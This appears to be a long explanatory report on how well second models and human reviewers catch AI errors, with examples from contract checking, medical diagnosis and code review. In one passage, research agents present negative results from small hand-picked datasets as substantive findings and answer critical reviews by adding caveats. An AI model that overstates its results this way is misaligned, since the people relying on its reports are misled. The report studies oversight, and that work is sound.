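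Both figures could describe the same pair of models. Suppose two models answer 1,000 multiple-choice questions and each gets 100 wrong, 33 of them in common. At least one model is wrong on 167 questions, so the overlap is 33/167, or about 20%. If they chose the same wrong option on 20 of those 33 questions, they would also match the 60% that Kim and colleagues found.

Errors that overlap by only 20% can still be correlated. Independent models with these error rates would share about 10 errors, not 33. The correlation in this example is about 0.26, well within the range of the judge panels above. So Peng and colleagues are right that strong judges are not interchangeable, but their result doesn't show that the judges' errors are independent.

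The figure an engineer needs depends on how the second model checks the output. If it gives a verdict on each output, the engineer needs to know how often both models fail on the same output. If it solves the problem itself and a program compares the two answers, the 60% matters as well, because a shared failure goes unnoticed only when the wrong answers match. If one model misreads a notice period as 60 days and the other as 45, the program detects the mismatch even though both answers are wrong.

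Kim and colleagues also tested using one model's answers as the answer key for grading others. The judge model gave credit for wrong answers that matched its own, which inflated the scores of models less accurate than itself, especially those from the same company. It marked down more accurate models when they were right and it was wrong. The researchers also found that more accurate models share more of their errors, which is one reason better models may not reduce the need for other kinds of checks.

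### A mixed pair of reviewers

Correlations among benchmark answers are only indirect evidence about how well models review documents. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) tested reviewing more directly. Claude Opus 4.6 produced 30 pieces of work in Korean (ten pieces of code, ten technical tutorials and ten presentation scripts), and each contained five planted errors. Song ran 900 review sessions under ten conditions, some with the same model and some with GPT-5.4 or one of two Gemini models.

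The main comparison was between two pairs of reviews. One review by Claude in a fresh session and one by GPT-5.4 together found 85 of the 150 errors (56.7%). Two reviews by Claude in fresh sessions found 64 (42.7%). The difference is unlikely to be due to chance (adjusted p = 0.006).

But GPT-5.4 may just have been the better reviewer. On average, a single review by GPT-5.4 found 39.8% of the errors, while one by Claude with the same instructions found 27.1%. Song also compared the mixed pair with two reviews by GPT-5.4 on the 29 pieces where no session had failed. The mixed pair found 82 of 145 errors and the two GPT-5.4 reviews found 76, a difference that was not statistically significant. The experiment therefore supports adding a strong outside reviewer to a same-model review, but it doesn't show whether the benefit comes from using a different model or a better one. Reviews by a weaker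 outside model, the lightweight Gemini 2.5 Flash, were no better overall than Claude's reviews of its own work.

The two models in the mixed pair were not fully independent either. In the main comparison, Claude found 56 of the 150 errors and GPT-5.4 found 64, with 35 in common. Together they found 85 and missed 65, while independent reviewers with the same success rates would have found about 96. The correlation between their misses was roughly 0.31.

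These figures warrant caution. The paper is a preprint by a single author, who left out 14 failed sessions and one run of a same-model condition because that run's records might not have been genuine model output. The remaining same-model records have no raw output to check them against. The three runs of fresh Claude reviews found 56, 37 and 29 errors, so the result depends a good deal on the run. An automatic matcher decided whether a reviewer had found an error, partly by comparing words with a description in Korean. Since 20 of Claude's 30 reviews in the first run were in English, the matcher may have undercounted the errors Claude found.

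Planted errors also differ from a model's real mistakes because Claude inserted them on instruction, rather than making them while trying to be right. Even if a model tends to repeat its own misreadings, there is no particular reason to expect it to overlook planted errors. An outside model might have a larger advantage on real mistakes.

A different model raises false alarms of its own. Song attributes 187 of the 1,995 false alarms by outside reviewers to gaps in the reviewer's knowledge. In most of these, the reviewer said that a feature or tool didn't exist, probably because it had not appeared in the reviewer's training data. Claude seemed better at reviewing code and the outside models at reviewing tutorials, but Song did not test whether these differences could be due to chance.

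### A second reader for the contracts

For the contract report, the choice of model may matter less than what the company gives it to read.

| The second model receives | What it can catch | What it is likely to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's report | Contradictions and faulty arithmetic | Any misreading that the report states consistently |
| The report and the clauses it quotes | A misreading of a quoted clause | A missed amendment, or an exception elsewhere in the contract |
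| The whole folder and a blank form | A missed amendment or an overlooked clause | A misreading to which both models are prone |

In the last arrangement, the second model fills in the end date, the notice period and the renewal terms without seeing the agent's entries, and a program compares the two forms. Each disagreement leads to a specific clause in a contract, which someone can look up in a minute. Agreement is stronger evidence here than in the other arrangements because the second model has done its own search of the contracts. But if an amendment was never put in the folder, every model that reads the folder will get the entry wrong, whichever company made the model.

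Asking about one thing at a time also helps. When Peng and colleagues put four or five requirements about a coding log into a single request, every model they tested became less accurate, often by more than ten percentage points. The effect on the shorter research reports was small. Long contracts may resemble the coding logs more, because the evidence for one answer can be spread over many pages.

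The company can measure the overlap on its own documents instead of relying on a correlation from a benchmark. It needs some contracts whose terms a lawyer has already established. It runs the agent on these contracts, gives the agent's wrong entries and some of its right ones to two candidate verifiers, and counts the errors that each misses and that both miss. Even 50 errors give only a rough estimate. If the true joint-miss rate is 10%, the verifiers will both miss five of the 50 on average, but the count could easily be two or nine.

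Such a test works for end dates and notice periods, where the lawyer's answer is hardly in doubt. The legal effect of a clause is harder to test. Two models from different companies may agree that clause 14 renews the contract because both have learned how such clauses usually work. If the law governing this contract treats such clauses differently, the models' agreement is evidence only of what is usual, and the entry is wrong.

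## How well do people catch a model's errors?

Two models can misread a contract in the same way, so a company will usually want a person to check the contract agent's report before acting on it. A lawyer who understands renewal clauses and has the contracts to hand may still approve a wrong entry because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output with too little scrutiny. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, reports that researchers first described this bias in aviation and later documented it among doctors using decision-support software.

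Checking a list is also more open-ended than producing one. A lawyer who draws up the renewal list has finished when every contract has an answer, but a lawyer who checks somebody else's list doesn't know whether it contains an error, where the error might be, or when to stop looking. If 2% of the entries are wrong and the errors fall at random, the first 40 entries will all be correct about 45% of the time (0.98⁴⁰). A lawyer who has found nothing in the first third of a 120-entry report will be tempted to read the rest faster.

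### Errors in a chain of reasoning

Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, measured how often ordinary readers notice such errors. They showed each of 800 online workers one case: a picture, a short description of a social situation, a model's verdict on whether the behaviour was acceptable, and the reasoning behind the verdict. Some of the reasoning was sound. In the rest, the researchers had removed a necessary step (an omission), inserted a contradiction, or added a detail that appeared in neither the picture nor the text (a hallucination). The workers said whether the reasoning contained a factual or logical error, then rated their agreement with the verdict and their trust in the system from 1 to 7.

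| Reasoning shown | Participants who reported an error | Balanced accuracy | Average trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 15.5% | | 3.23 |
| Omission | 39.4% | 0.62 | 2.86 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 0.77 | 2.33 |
| Hallucination | 66.3% | 0.75 | 2.22 |

The balanced accuracy in the third column is calculated from each row's detection rate and the 15.5% false alarm rate. For omissions it is slightly above 0.50, the score for guessing. The participants had an advantage over most readers because the researchers asked them outright whether there was an error. But they were not experts and had nothing at stake.

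People who missed an error rated the verdict and the system about as highly as people who had read sound reasoning. In 27.5% of the cases with an omission, the participant missed it and still reported high agreement or trust, about twice the rate for the other two errors. Some participants may have thought the missing step too obvious to state and filled it in themselves rather than overlooking it.

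Participants also reported errors less often when the reasoning sounded confident. When it contained phrases such as "it is evident that", 40.5% reported an error, compared with 50.4% when it was hedged with words such as "might". Trust hardly changed. The averages suggest that these percentages include responses to reasoning without errors, so part of the difference may be that confident wording led to fewer false alarms. But the effect was largest for omissions, which were the most important errors for readers to catch.

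Six models that did the same task were also worse at detecting omissions than contradictions. Depending on the model, they detected 30% to 68% of the omissions and 70% to 94% of the contradictions. A human reviewer's errors therefore can't be assumed to be independent of a model reviewer's. If both tend to miss omissions, adding a person to a model check will help less with omissions than with other errors.

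Doctors may not share LLM judges' particular difficulty with omissions. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, tested eight designs of LLM judge on notes like those written by AI scribes, programs that draft a medical record from a conversation between doctor and patient. The judges scored a note with a false addition or alteration below the correct version in 79% to 94% of pairs, depending on the design. When the error was an omission, the range was 50% to 63%, where 50% is chance. In an earlier experiment by Biro and colleagues, which the paper cites, physicians caught planted omissions about as often as other errors.

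One possible reason is that a doctor knows what a note about chest pain should contain and looks for each item, whereas a reader of a moral argument has no such list. Nobody has tested this explanation directly. Even in healthcare, omissions may be the hardest errors to identify, according to *For the record*, a review of AI note-taking. They are also common, making up between 54% and 86.3% of all errors in three published audits of AI scribes that Fox and colleagues cite.

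### Doctors who receive wrong advice

Participants in Park's experiment only had to spot a flaw. A doctor who consults a model also has to reach a diagnosis, and wrong advice can change it. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues that found the largest effect. Twenty-seven radiologists graded 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion, alongside suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The researchers had made up the suggestions, with the first 10 all correct to build confidence and 12 of the next 40 wrong.

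| Experience of the radiologist | Correct grades, suggestion right | Correct grades, suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group read fewer than half of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was wrong. The experiment did not involve a language model, and a product that was wrong on 12 of 40 cases would probably not stay in use for long.

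*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a trial in Pakistan in which 44 physicians had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. All had completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate a model's output critically. They could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations or ignore them. For half of the physicians, the researchers had inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the cases.

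The physicians given error-free recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those given flawed ones scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, about 70% of the participants consulted ChatGPT. If the flawed advice affected only those who consulted it, their scores dropped by about 20 points on average.

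The course did not make the physicians immune to flawed advice. Since everyone took it, the trial can't show whether untrained physicians would have done worse. It also doesn't give a detection rate. The physicians given flawed advice chose the correct diagnosis 76.1% of the time, compared with 90.5% in the other group. If these figures cover all six cases, and the two groups did equally well on the three cases with sound advice, the group given flawed advice still reached the right diagnosis in about 62% of the cases with an error.

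Part of the 14-point drop may reflect the loss of useful help rather than harm from errors, because the comparison group had good advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* summarises a simulated study of 223 healthcare professionals that included a baseline without AI. Correct recommendations helped a great deal, and wrong ones reduced accuracy to well below that baseline.

Most of the evidence on expertise agrees with the mammogram experiment. The same article reports that junior trainees and non-specialists agree with wrong AI output more often. In a breast-imaging simulation, *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, more advanced training was associated with far lower odds of automation bias (an odds ratio of 0.09), but only 20 residents took part, so the size of that effect is very uncertain.

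### Programmers who know there is a bug

Programmers often have an advantage over doctors, because they can run the work they are checking. Pădurean, Mahapatra and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Is Wrong on Purpose*, studied 917 students in an introductory programming course. The students were much less experienced than professional code reviewers, but they had to do a similar job, reading and repairing code that a model had written. The course software worked like this:

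1. The student described a program in words, and GPT-4o-mini wrote the code.
2. The software ran the code against hidden tests. If it failed, the student received it unchanged.
3. If it passed, the software asked the model for five faulty versions and gave the student the first one that compiled but failed a test.
4. The student could edit the code or send a new prompt, which usually led to another bug.

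In 2,636 sessions, students were more likely to edit the code directly after a planted bug than after one of the model's own failures, which more often led them to rewrite the prompt. Their next attempt also succeeded more often after a planted bug. Both responses make sense, since a planted bug was usually one small fault in a correct program, while many of the model's own failures came from an unclear request.

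The course had warned all the students that the model was likely to make mistakes, so the results can't show whether the warning helped. They also don't include a detection rate, because the software reported the failed tests. The students knew there was an error and only had to find and fix it. An engineer can give human reviewers the same advantage by running every available automatic check first and passing on the failures with the code.

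### What people say they do

Outside experiments, most evidence about checking is self-reported. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025) surveyed 192 people in German-speaking countries about their use of ChatGPT. Among those who used such models, 38% said they always checked the output, 51% said they checked selectively, and 11% said they never checked.

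Some of the people who said they checked everything also wrote that they accepted summaries uncritically, perhaps because they didn't think of a summary as something to check. Self-reports depend on what each person counts as checking, which could be a glance or a search for the source. A survey also can't measure what share of errors people catch, because they can't report the ones they missed. In this survey, 14% of respondents weren't sure whether they had ever encountered a hallucination.

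Self-reports are more informative about how people decide what to check. A quarter of the participants said they adjusted their checks to the likely consequences of an error, which is sensible. Others decided by whether an answer seemed odd. One wrote, "I only verify them if the answers seem wrong or unclear to me." Someone following this rule will catch clumsy errors but miss well-written ones, such as a plausible but wrong notice period of 60 days.

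Ryser and colleagues cite a less encouraging survey by KPMG and the University of Melbourne, in which 66% of employees relied on model output without checking its accuracy. This need not conflict with the 11% above, because someone who checks selectively also relies on unchecked output some of the time, and could belong to the 51% in one survey and the 66% in the other. Ryser and colleagues also recruited partly through their university and LinkedIn, which may have attracted people with more interest in the subject.

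Doctors describe themselves just as confidently. In *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning*, an interview study of trainee general practitioners in Germany, one participant said of an AI answer, "I would never simply adopt it or rely on it." Most participants insisted that the decision remained theirs, though three admitted that a model's output had once put them at risk of being strongly influenced. The physicians in the ChatGPT trial also made every decision themselves, but the flawed advice still lowered their scores.

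### What experts judge that tests do not

Despite these results, human review can find some faults that are hard to find in any other way. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, took the research questions from two unpublished machine-learning papers and gave each to an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8. Each agent had six days, $3,000 of model usage, additional computing power for experiments and access to the web to produce a paper fit for a leading conference. The researchers who wrote the original papers, and had spent months on the same questions, then reviewed the agents' work.

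The agents did all the engineering without human help. A test of whether their code ran would have given a favourable result. The reviewers gave these scores:

| Criterion | First paper | Second paper |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 2 out of 4 | 1 out of 4 |
| Clarity | 1 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Significance | 2 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Originality | 3 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Overall | 2 out of 6 | 1 out of 6 |
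| Reviewer's confidence | 4 out of 5 | 5 out of 5 |

Both papers were clear rejections. The reviewers objected that the choice of data and experiments was unprincipled and that the conclusions did not follow from the evidence. The agents had tested promising ideas on small, hand-picked or synthetic datasets and presented the negative results as substantive findings. An experiment can run without errors and still be too small to support any conclusion. A test suite cannot detect this unless someone has already worked out how large the experiment should be.

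Models had noticed many of the same problems as the experts. Kirgis and colleagues instructed the agents to seek reviews from other AI systems, and in dozens of rounds these reviews never recommended acceptance. The agents responded mainly by adding caveats and did not start again with a better design. The experts' advantage therefore came partly from their authority to reject the work. An agent that can decide how to answer its critics may keep revising a paper it should abandon.

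Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them and may have preferred their own approach to the question. Nearly all the same failures occurred when one of the projects was repeated with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, which makes it less likely that a single model or program caused them.

Experts agree much less about work of middling quality. Kirgis and colleagues describe two experiments, in 2014 and 2021, in which the NeurIPS conference sent the same papers to two committees. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and a second committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. A reviewer's verdict on a borderline paper is therefore weak evidence about its quality, but overall scores of 1 and 2 out of 6 are some way below borderline.

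Models don't yet offer an obvious replacement for that judgment. In *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, Alharbi (2026) had two older open-weight models review 165 conference submissions. Their average scores ranged from 7.0 to 8.1 out of 10 for every group of papers, including those that human reviewers had clearly rejected with an average of 3.4. The wide spread among the human scores is expected, because Alharbi sorted the papers partly by those scores. The models still did poorly, since their scores failed to separate the groups, although current models may do better.

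### Where review works

The case for human review is strongest where a reader can compare the output with something familiar. *For the record* reports that human review reduced clinically significant errors in notes made by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. Many speech-recognition errors turn a sensible sentence into an odd one, which a reader can notice. Notes by language models read more smoothly, so reviewers may catch fewer of their errors.

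This fits a finding in *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* that people defer more to an algorithm as its output becomes harder to check. The radiologists in Dratsch's experiment had to make a difficult judgment about an image, with no quick way to check it. To check many entries in the contract report, the lawyer only has to open a file and read a sentence.

Another encouraging result comes from a randomised trial in ordinary clinical work, *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, in which researchers looked for signs that specialists copied a chatbot's assessments. They tried to train a classifier to distinguish notes by doctors who had the chatbot's help from notes by those who did not, and it performed near chance. The researchers consider this compelling evidence that the doctors weren't copying. It is weaker evidence that the doctors would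 catch errors, because doctors who receive mostly good assessments will write similar notes whether or not they copy the assessments.

A reviewer who misses many errors can still be useful. If six entries in the contract report are wrong and the lawyer finds 40% of them, the company avoids two or three mistakes on average. But colleagues may treat the lawyer's signature as proof that the report is correct, when it still contains three or four errors.

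### Which remedies help?

A reviewer can find more errors simply by objecting to more of everything. To tell whether a remedy improves checking, an experimenter has to measure false alarms as well as detections. Park and colleagues did this when they changed the instructions for models that looked for omissions:

| Instruction to the model | Omissions detected | False alarms on sound reasoning | Balanced accuracy |
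|---|---|---|---|
| A general question about errors | 31% | 20% | 0.56 |
| A description of the types of error | 79% | 20% | 0.80 |
| A request aimed at omissions | 90% | 50% | 0.70 |

Models checked reasoning more accurately when the prompt described the types of error. When asked to look for omissions, they found more of them than with either of the other prompts, but they also rejected half of the sound reasoning. Few trials with people report both how many errors they catch and how much sound work they reject, so it is often unclear whether a remedy helps people tell good work from bad or only makes them reject more of it.

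Explanations are the most popular remedy, but they have a poor record. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that they do not consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong recommendations. *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration* (Teng, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial with 111 medical students in which misleading explanations lowered diagnostic accuracy, while correct ones did not significantly improve it compared with no explanation. When a model claims that clause 14 renews a contract, the lawyer can check the claim against the clause itself, whereas the model's argument only adds text that the lawyer may find persuasive.

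There is better evidence for pointing the reader to a particular doubt. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians diagnosed six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1. The advice contained deliberate errors in three of the cases. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a traffic light and a rating averaged across three models from different families. These physicians scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

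The trial measured the quality of the diagnoses, not the number of errors caught. Still, the result is hard to explain only by physicians agreeing with ChatGPT less often, because a physician who distrusted every recommendation would also have lost good advice in the three cases where the recommendations were sound. The researchers introduced the benchmark figure and the traffic light together, so they can't tell which one helped. The lights also depend on models that may share ChatGPT's mistakes, and a green light on a shared mistake could make physicians more likely to accept it.

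To find omissions in medical notes, Fox and colleagues had a model list the facts established in the consultation and then check whether each one appeared in the note. Running the checks separately found 24.6% of the flawed notes with 2.7% false alarms, while doing the whole procedure in a single request found 36.9% with 6.2% false alarms. Both versions missed most of the flawed notes, but they improved on earlier judges, which could not reliably tell a note with an omission from a complete one. Each flag from the separate checks names the missing fact, so a doctor can confirm or dismiss it without rereading the whole note. On ten notes where this method and the best ordinary judge disagreed, a physician sided with the method every time. The physician was one of the paper's authors, though some of the reviewing was blind.

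Asking reviewers to answer before they see the model's answer should keep it from steering them. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* describes radiology residents who graded mammograms, saw an AI's assessment and could then revise their grades. Sometimes they changed a grade because the AI had drawn their attention to something they had overlooked, and about as often because they trusted the AI more than themselves. When they changed only their confidence, trust in the AI was the main reason. The study had no comparison group that saw the AI's answer first, so it can't show whether answering first helped residents catch more of the AI's errors. Answering first does leave a record of the reviewer's original judgment, so a supervisor can see when the reviewer switched to the model's answer and ask why.

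The lawyer could do the same with the contracts by filling in a blank form, as a second model might, and a program could then compare the lawyer's entries with the agent's. A lawyer's time costs much more than a model's, so this is easier to justify for a few important fields than for the whole report.

The evidence for a forced delay is weaker. Park and colleagues cite a 2021 experiment by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos in which, according to its title, measures that make people think before deciding "can reduce overreliance on AI". People who rely less on AI may catch more errors, or they may just object more often. Park and colleagues also found that detection rates in their own study stayed about the same when they excluded the fastest responses. The rates should have risen if haste had caused most of the missed errors. A delay may not help reviewers who have nothing to check the output against.

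Planted errors are useful mainly for measurement. The company can copy the agent's report, change some correct entries, and count how many of the changes the lawyer finds and how many untouched entries the lawyer wrongly rejects. These counts give the two rates that most trials leave out. As with the test of two model verifiers, a small number of errors gives only a rough estimate. If the lawyer finds 12 out of 20, the true detection rate could plausibly be from about 36% to 81%. The changes should also resemble the agent's real mistakes, and someone has to remove them before anyone uses the report. The results from Pădurean's students don't show whether knowing about planted errors makes reviewers more attentive, because the software told the students when their code had failed.

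The evidence for limiting workload has a similar gap. The physicians in the two ChatGPT trials had six cases each, and Park's participants had one, so these experiments don't measure how well people review their hundredth item. The time needed for review is easier to estimate. *For the record* describes a simulation in which clinicians took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each draft note. At that rate, 20 notes would take an hour and a half. If the lawyer needs five minutes for each of the 120 contracts, the review takes ten hours. With only two hours, the lawyer has one minute per contract, which is enough to confirm that a quoted clause exists but not to look for an amendment that changes it.

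## Why can a more capable model need more checking?

If the company gives the contract agent a better model, it can expect fewer wrong entries in the report. It will probably also give the agent more contracts to read and let it do more on its own, and the errors that remain may be harder to spot. Whether fewer errors get through depends on how these changes combine:

undetected errors = N × e × (1 − d)

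Here N is the number of outputs, e is the error rate (the share of outputs that are wrong) and d is the detection rate. Multiplying the result by the average loss from an undetected error gives the expected loss. The figures in this table are invented:

| | N | e | d | Undetected errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 1,000 | 10% | 80% | 20 |
| Better model, nothing else changes | 1,000 | 4% | 80% | 8 |
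| Better model, errors harder to catch | 1,000 | 4% | 50% | 20 |
| Better model, more use | 5,000 | 4% | 80% | 40 |
| Better model, both changes | 5,000 | 4% | 50% | 100 |

The better model would leave far fewer undetected errors if nothing else changed. But the drop in detection cancels that gain, and because volume is also five times higher, the company has five times as many undetected errors as before. To get back to 20 undetected errors, it would have to catch 90% of the errors, a larger share than it caught with the worse model.

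In both the first row and the last, 2% of outputs have an undetected error, so someone who relies on a single entry is no worse off. The company gets 4,800 correct entries instead of 900 and may well think the trade worthwhile. A more capable model therefore needs more checking only if the changes in volume, detection and loss together outweigh the fall in the error rate, and the evidence for each of these changes is different.

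### Are a better model's errors harder to catch?

Most models explain their answers, and the explanation is often all a reader has to go on. Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Justified or Just Convincing?*, measure how well such explanations help a reader tell right answers from wrong ones, which they call error verifiability. The measurement goes like this:

1. A rater sees a question and a model's answer, without the explanation, and judges whether the answer is right.
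2. A rater judges the same answer with the explanation.
3. The researchers sort the answers into four groups, according to whether the answer was right and whether the judgment without the explanation was right.
4. In each group they calculate the share of judgments with the explanation that were right. The score is the average of the four shares.

In symbols,

v = ¼ (v_FP + v_TN + v_FN + v_TP)

FP stands for wrong answers that the rater accepted without the explanation, and TN for wrong answers that the rater rejected. TP stands for right answers that the rater accepted, and FN for right answers that the rater rejected. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Because the right answers as a group count as much as the wrong answers, a rater who accepts everything scores 0.5 even if the model is right 90% of the time.

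The raters were three small commercial models (GPT-4.1-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite). They judged seven models' answers to 200 questions from each of five benchmarks: GSM8K (school arithmetic), MATH500 (competition mathematics), MMLU and MMLU-Pro (academic multiple choice) and TruthfulQA. Each cell shows the verifiability score, with the model's accuracy in brackets.

| Model | GSM8K | MATH500 | MMLU | MMLU-Pro | TruthfulQA |
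|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.80 (78%) | 0.76 (47%) | 0.63 (62%) | 0.63 (40%) | 0.64 (55%) |
| Tulu 3.1 8B | 0.79 (88%) | 0.78 (49%) | 0.65 (63%) | 0.70 (38%) | 0.67 (39%) |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.76 (75%) | 0.77 (33%) | 0.65 (56%) | 0.68 (29%) | 0.67 (42%) |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.65 (98%) | 0.52 (98%) | 0.64 (71%) | 0.66 (51%) | 0.67 (66%) |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.57 (96%) | 0.57 (99%) | 0.56 (83%) | 0.62 (79%) | 0.57 (83%) |
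| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.64 (97%) | 0.83 (90%) | 0.59 (77%) | 0.64 (80%) | 0.60 (72%) |
| Grok-4 | 0.63 (93%) | 0.77 (79%) | 0.54 (72%) | 0.62 (69%) | 0.55 (78%) |

On every benchmark, the three less accurate models at the top have a higher average score than the four below them. One exception to the pattern is Llama 4 Maverick, which has the highest score on MATH500 although it got 90% of the answers right. Size doesn't explain the pattern, since Zhu and colleagues count Qwen3, which has only 8 billion parameters, among their frontier models.

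The low scores come almost entirely from wrong answers. When the raters read DeepSeek-V3's explanations on GSM8K, they accepted at least 95% of its right answers. But they also accepted 93% of the wrong answers they had accepted without the explanation, and 74% of the wrong answers they had rejected without it. The procedure may explain part of this shift from rejecting to accepting, because the raters could reason briefly before judging an answer without an explanation but had to judge explained answers immediately.

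Zhu and colleagues also followed two small models, Tulu and OLMo, through their training. They suspect that preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of answers which one is preferred, makes errors harder to catch because it makes explanations more fluent even when the answer is wrong. On GSM8K, this stage raised Tulu's accuracy from 66% to 82%. But of the wrong answers that raters had accepted without the explanation, the share they caught with the explanation fell from 72% to 60%.

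The other benchmarks partly support this explanation. For both models on all four benchmarks, preference training lowered the share of wrong answers that raters kept rejecting after they saw the explanation. But the overall score fell only on GSM8K. It rose on the other three because right answers became easier to recognise. The measurements are also rather noisy. Of the finished Tulu model's wrong GSM8K answers that raters accepted without the explanation, the paper's tables give both 66% and 51% as the share they caught with it. That gap is larger than the drop attributed to preference training.

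### Worse explanations or harder questions?

A model that gets 98% of the questions right makes its few mistakes on the hardest ones, where any reader would struggle. The score could therefore fall as models improve, even if their explanations stayed just as good.

The four groups remove some of this effect. An answer that the rater misjudged without an explanation was presumably hard to judge, and the score gives easy and hard cases the same weight for every model. But with only two levels of difficulty, DeepSeek-V3's errors may still be harder to judge than OLMo's within each level, and the score doesn't correct for that. Half of DeepSeek-V3's score on MATH500 also depends on the 1.5% of answers that it got wrong.

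A better comparison would use the same questions for every model. Zhou and colleagues' experiment on verifying solutions came close, and verifiers still caught far fewer of the stronger models' errors. So harder questions are probably not the whole explanation.

Zhu and colleagues also show that, with the question and answer fixed, readers catch more errors when the explanation contains new information about where it might be wrong. They had a model compare each mathematical solution with alternative solutions to the same problem and rewrite the explanation to point out disagreements. This raised the score for all three models tested, by 0.02 to 0.08. For factual questions, they had Claude Sonnet 4.5 check each claim and added its objections to the text, which raised the score by 0.03 to 0.09. Hedged wording had little effect. Rewriting the explanation in numbered steps, in a more formal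 style or in fewer words gave no consistent gain, and all three rewrites lowered the score on GSM8K.

The evidence from people is limited. Nineteen undergraduates who had passed a qualifying test each judged eight answers without explanations and eight with them, from a pool of 40 MATH500 problems. They were right 83.6% of the time without explanations and 80.9% with them, a difference of about four judgments out of some 150 in each condition, which is too few to show that explanations did any harm. The study mainly tested whether the model raters judge as people do. On explained answers, the model raters agreed moderately with the students, scoring 0.50 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The students did not compare strong models with weak ones, so the study can't show whether people also have more trouble with a stronger model's errors.

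These results can go into the formula. Zhu and colleagues don't report a single detection rate for wrong answers, but it must lie between the rates for the two groups of wrong answers. For 1,000 questions, that gives these ranges:

| Benchmark | OLMo 2 7B: wrong answers | OLMo 2 7B: undetected | DeepSeek-V3: wrong answers | DeepSeek-V3: undetected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 246 | 68–131 | 41 | 30–38 |
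| MATH500 | 671 | 62–195 | 15 | 11–15 |
| MMLU | 437 | 68–228 | 167 | 121–158 |
| MMLU-Pro | 714 | 58–299 | 206 | 125–170 |
| TruthfulQA | 582 | 97–350 | 167 | 100–150 |

In mathematics the more accurate model, DeepSeek-V3, leaves fewer undetected errors than OLMo, even though the raters catch a much smaller share of its errors. On the factual questions the ranges overlap, so either model could leave more. Even in mathematics, DeepSeek-V3 would leave more undetected errors if someone used it for five times as many arithmetic problems as OLMo (151 to 190, compared with 68 to 131).

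### More output than anyone can review

Detection can also fall simply because there is more to check. Suppose reviewers have time to examine C outputs, choose them at random and catch a share q of the errors in the ones they examine. Once N exceeds C,

undetected errors = e × (N − qC)

Suppose we can check C = 1,000 outputs and catch q = 80% of the errors in them. The old model's 1,000 outputs leave 20 undetected errors, as before. A better model that produces 5,000 outputs with a 4% error rate leaves 168, even if its errors are just as easy to spot. To leave only 20, it would need an error rate of about 0.5%.

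Something like this happened at a software company. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 of its developers between January 2024 and April 2026. In June 2025 the chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year, and the company placed no limit on spending for AI coding tools.

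By April 2026 the average active developer was producing 44.3 pull requests a month, up from 21.2 in early 2025. The total number of pull requests had grown 3.1 times, while the number of reviewers had grown only 1.5 times.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

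If these shares apply to the same period as the growth in volume, about 99 pull requests later went through without human review for every 11 that did before. People commented on more pull requests in total, roughly 65 for every 39 before, but they no longer kept up with the volume. The typical reviewer still wrote about three commented reviews a month and gave about twice as many approvals without comment.

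Reviewers may read carefully and approve without commenting, so these figures measure visible review, not the share of errors they caught. The automated reviews may also have caught many of the errors that people would have found. He and colleagues couldn't measure either effect directly, and looked for signs that quality had suffered.

They found little evidence that more serious errors were slipping through. The share of pull requests that reverse an earlier change fell slightly. Developers opened more bug fixes after pull requests marked as AI-written, but they also opened more requests for new features, and the two increases were nearly equal. The merge rate fell only from 91% to 85%, although it is a poor measure of quality once the company has made approval easier. If many more serious errors were getting through, one would expect reversals to grow faster than pull requests. Among developers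 who used AI, reversals grew by a factor of 1.4, while all pull requests grew by a factor of 1.8.

This is the study's best evidence against the pessimistic reading. It is good evidence that quality did not suddenly collapse, but weaker evidence that undetected errors stayed rare, because someone has to notice an error before reversing a change. He and colleagues say their measures miss defects, incidents and code that is hard to maintain. Bug fixes per developer also grew 2.6 times, faster than other work, and the data can't show whether developers were fixing old bugs or new ones. Even if the error rate per pull request had stayed the same, tripling the number of pull requests would have tripled the number of errors.

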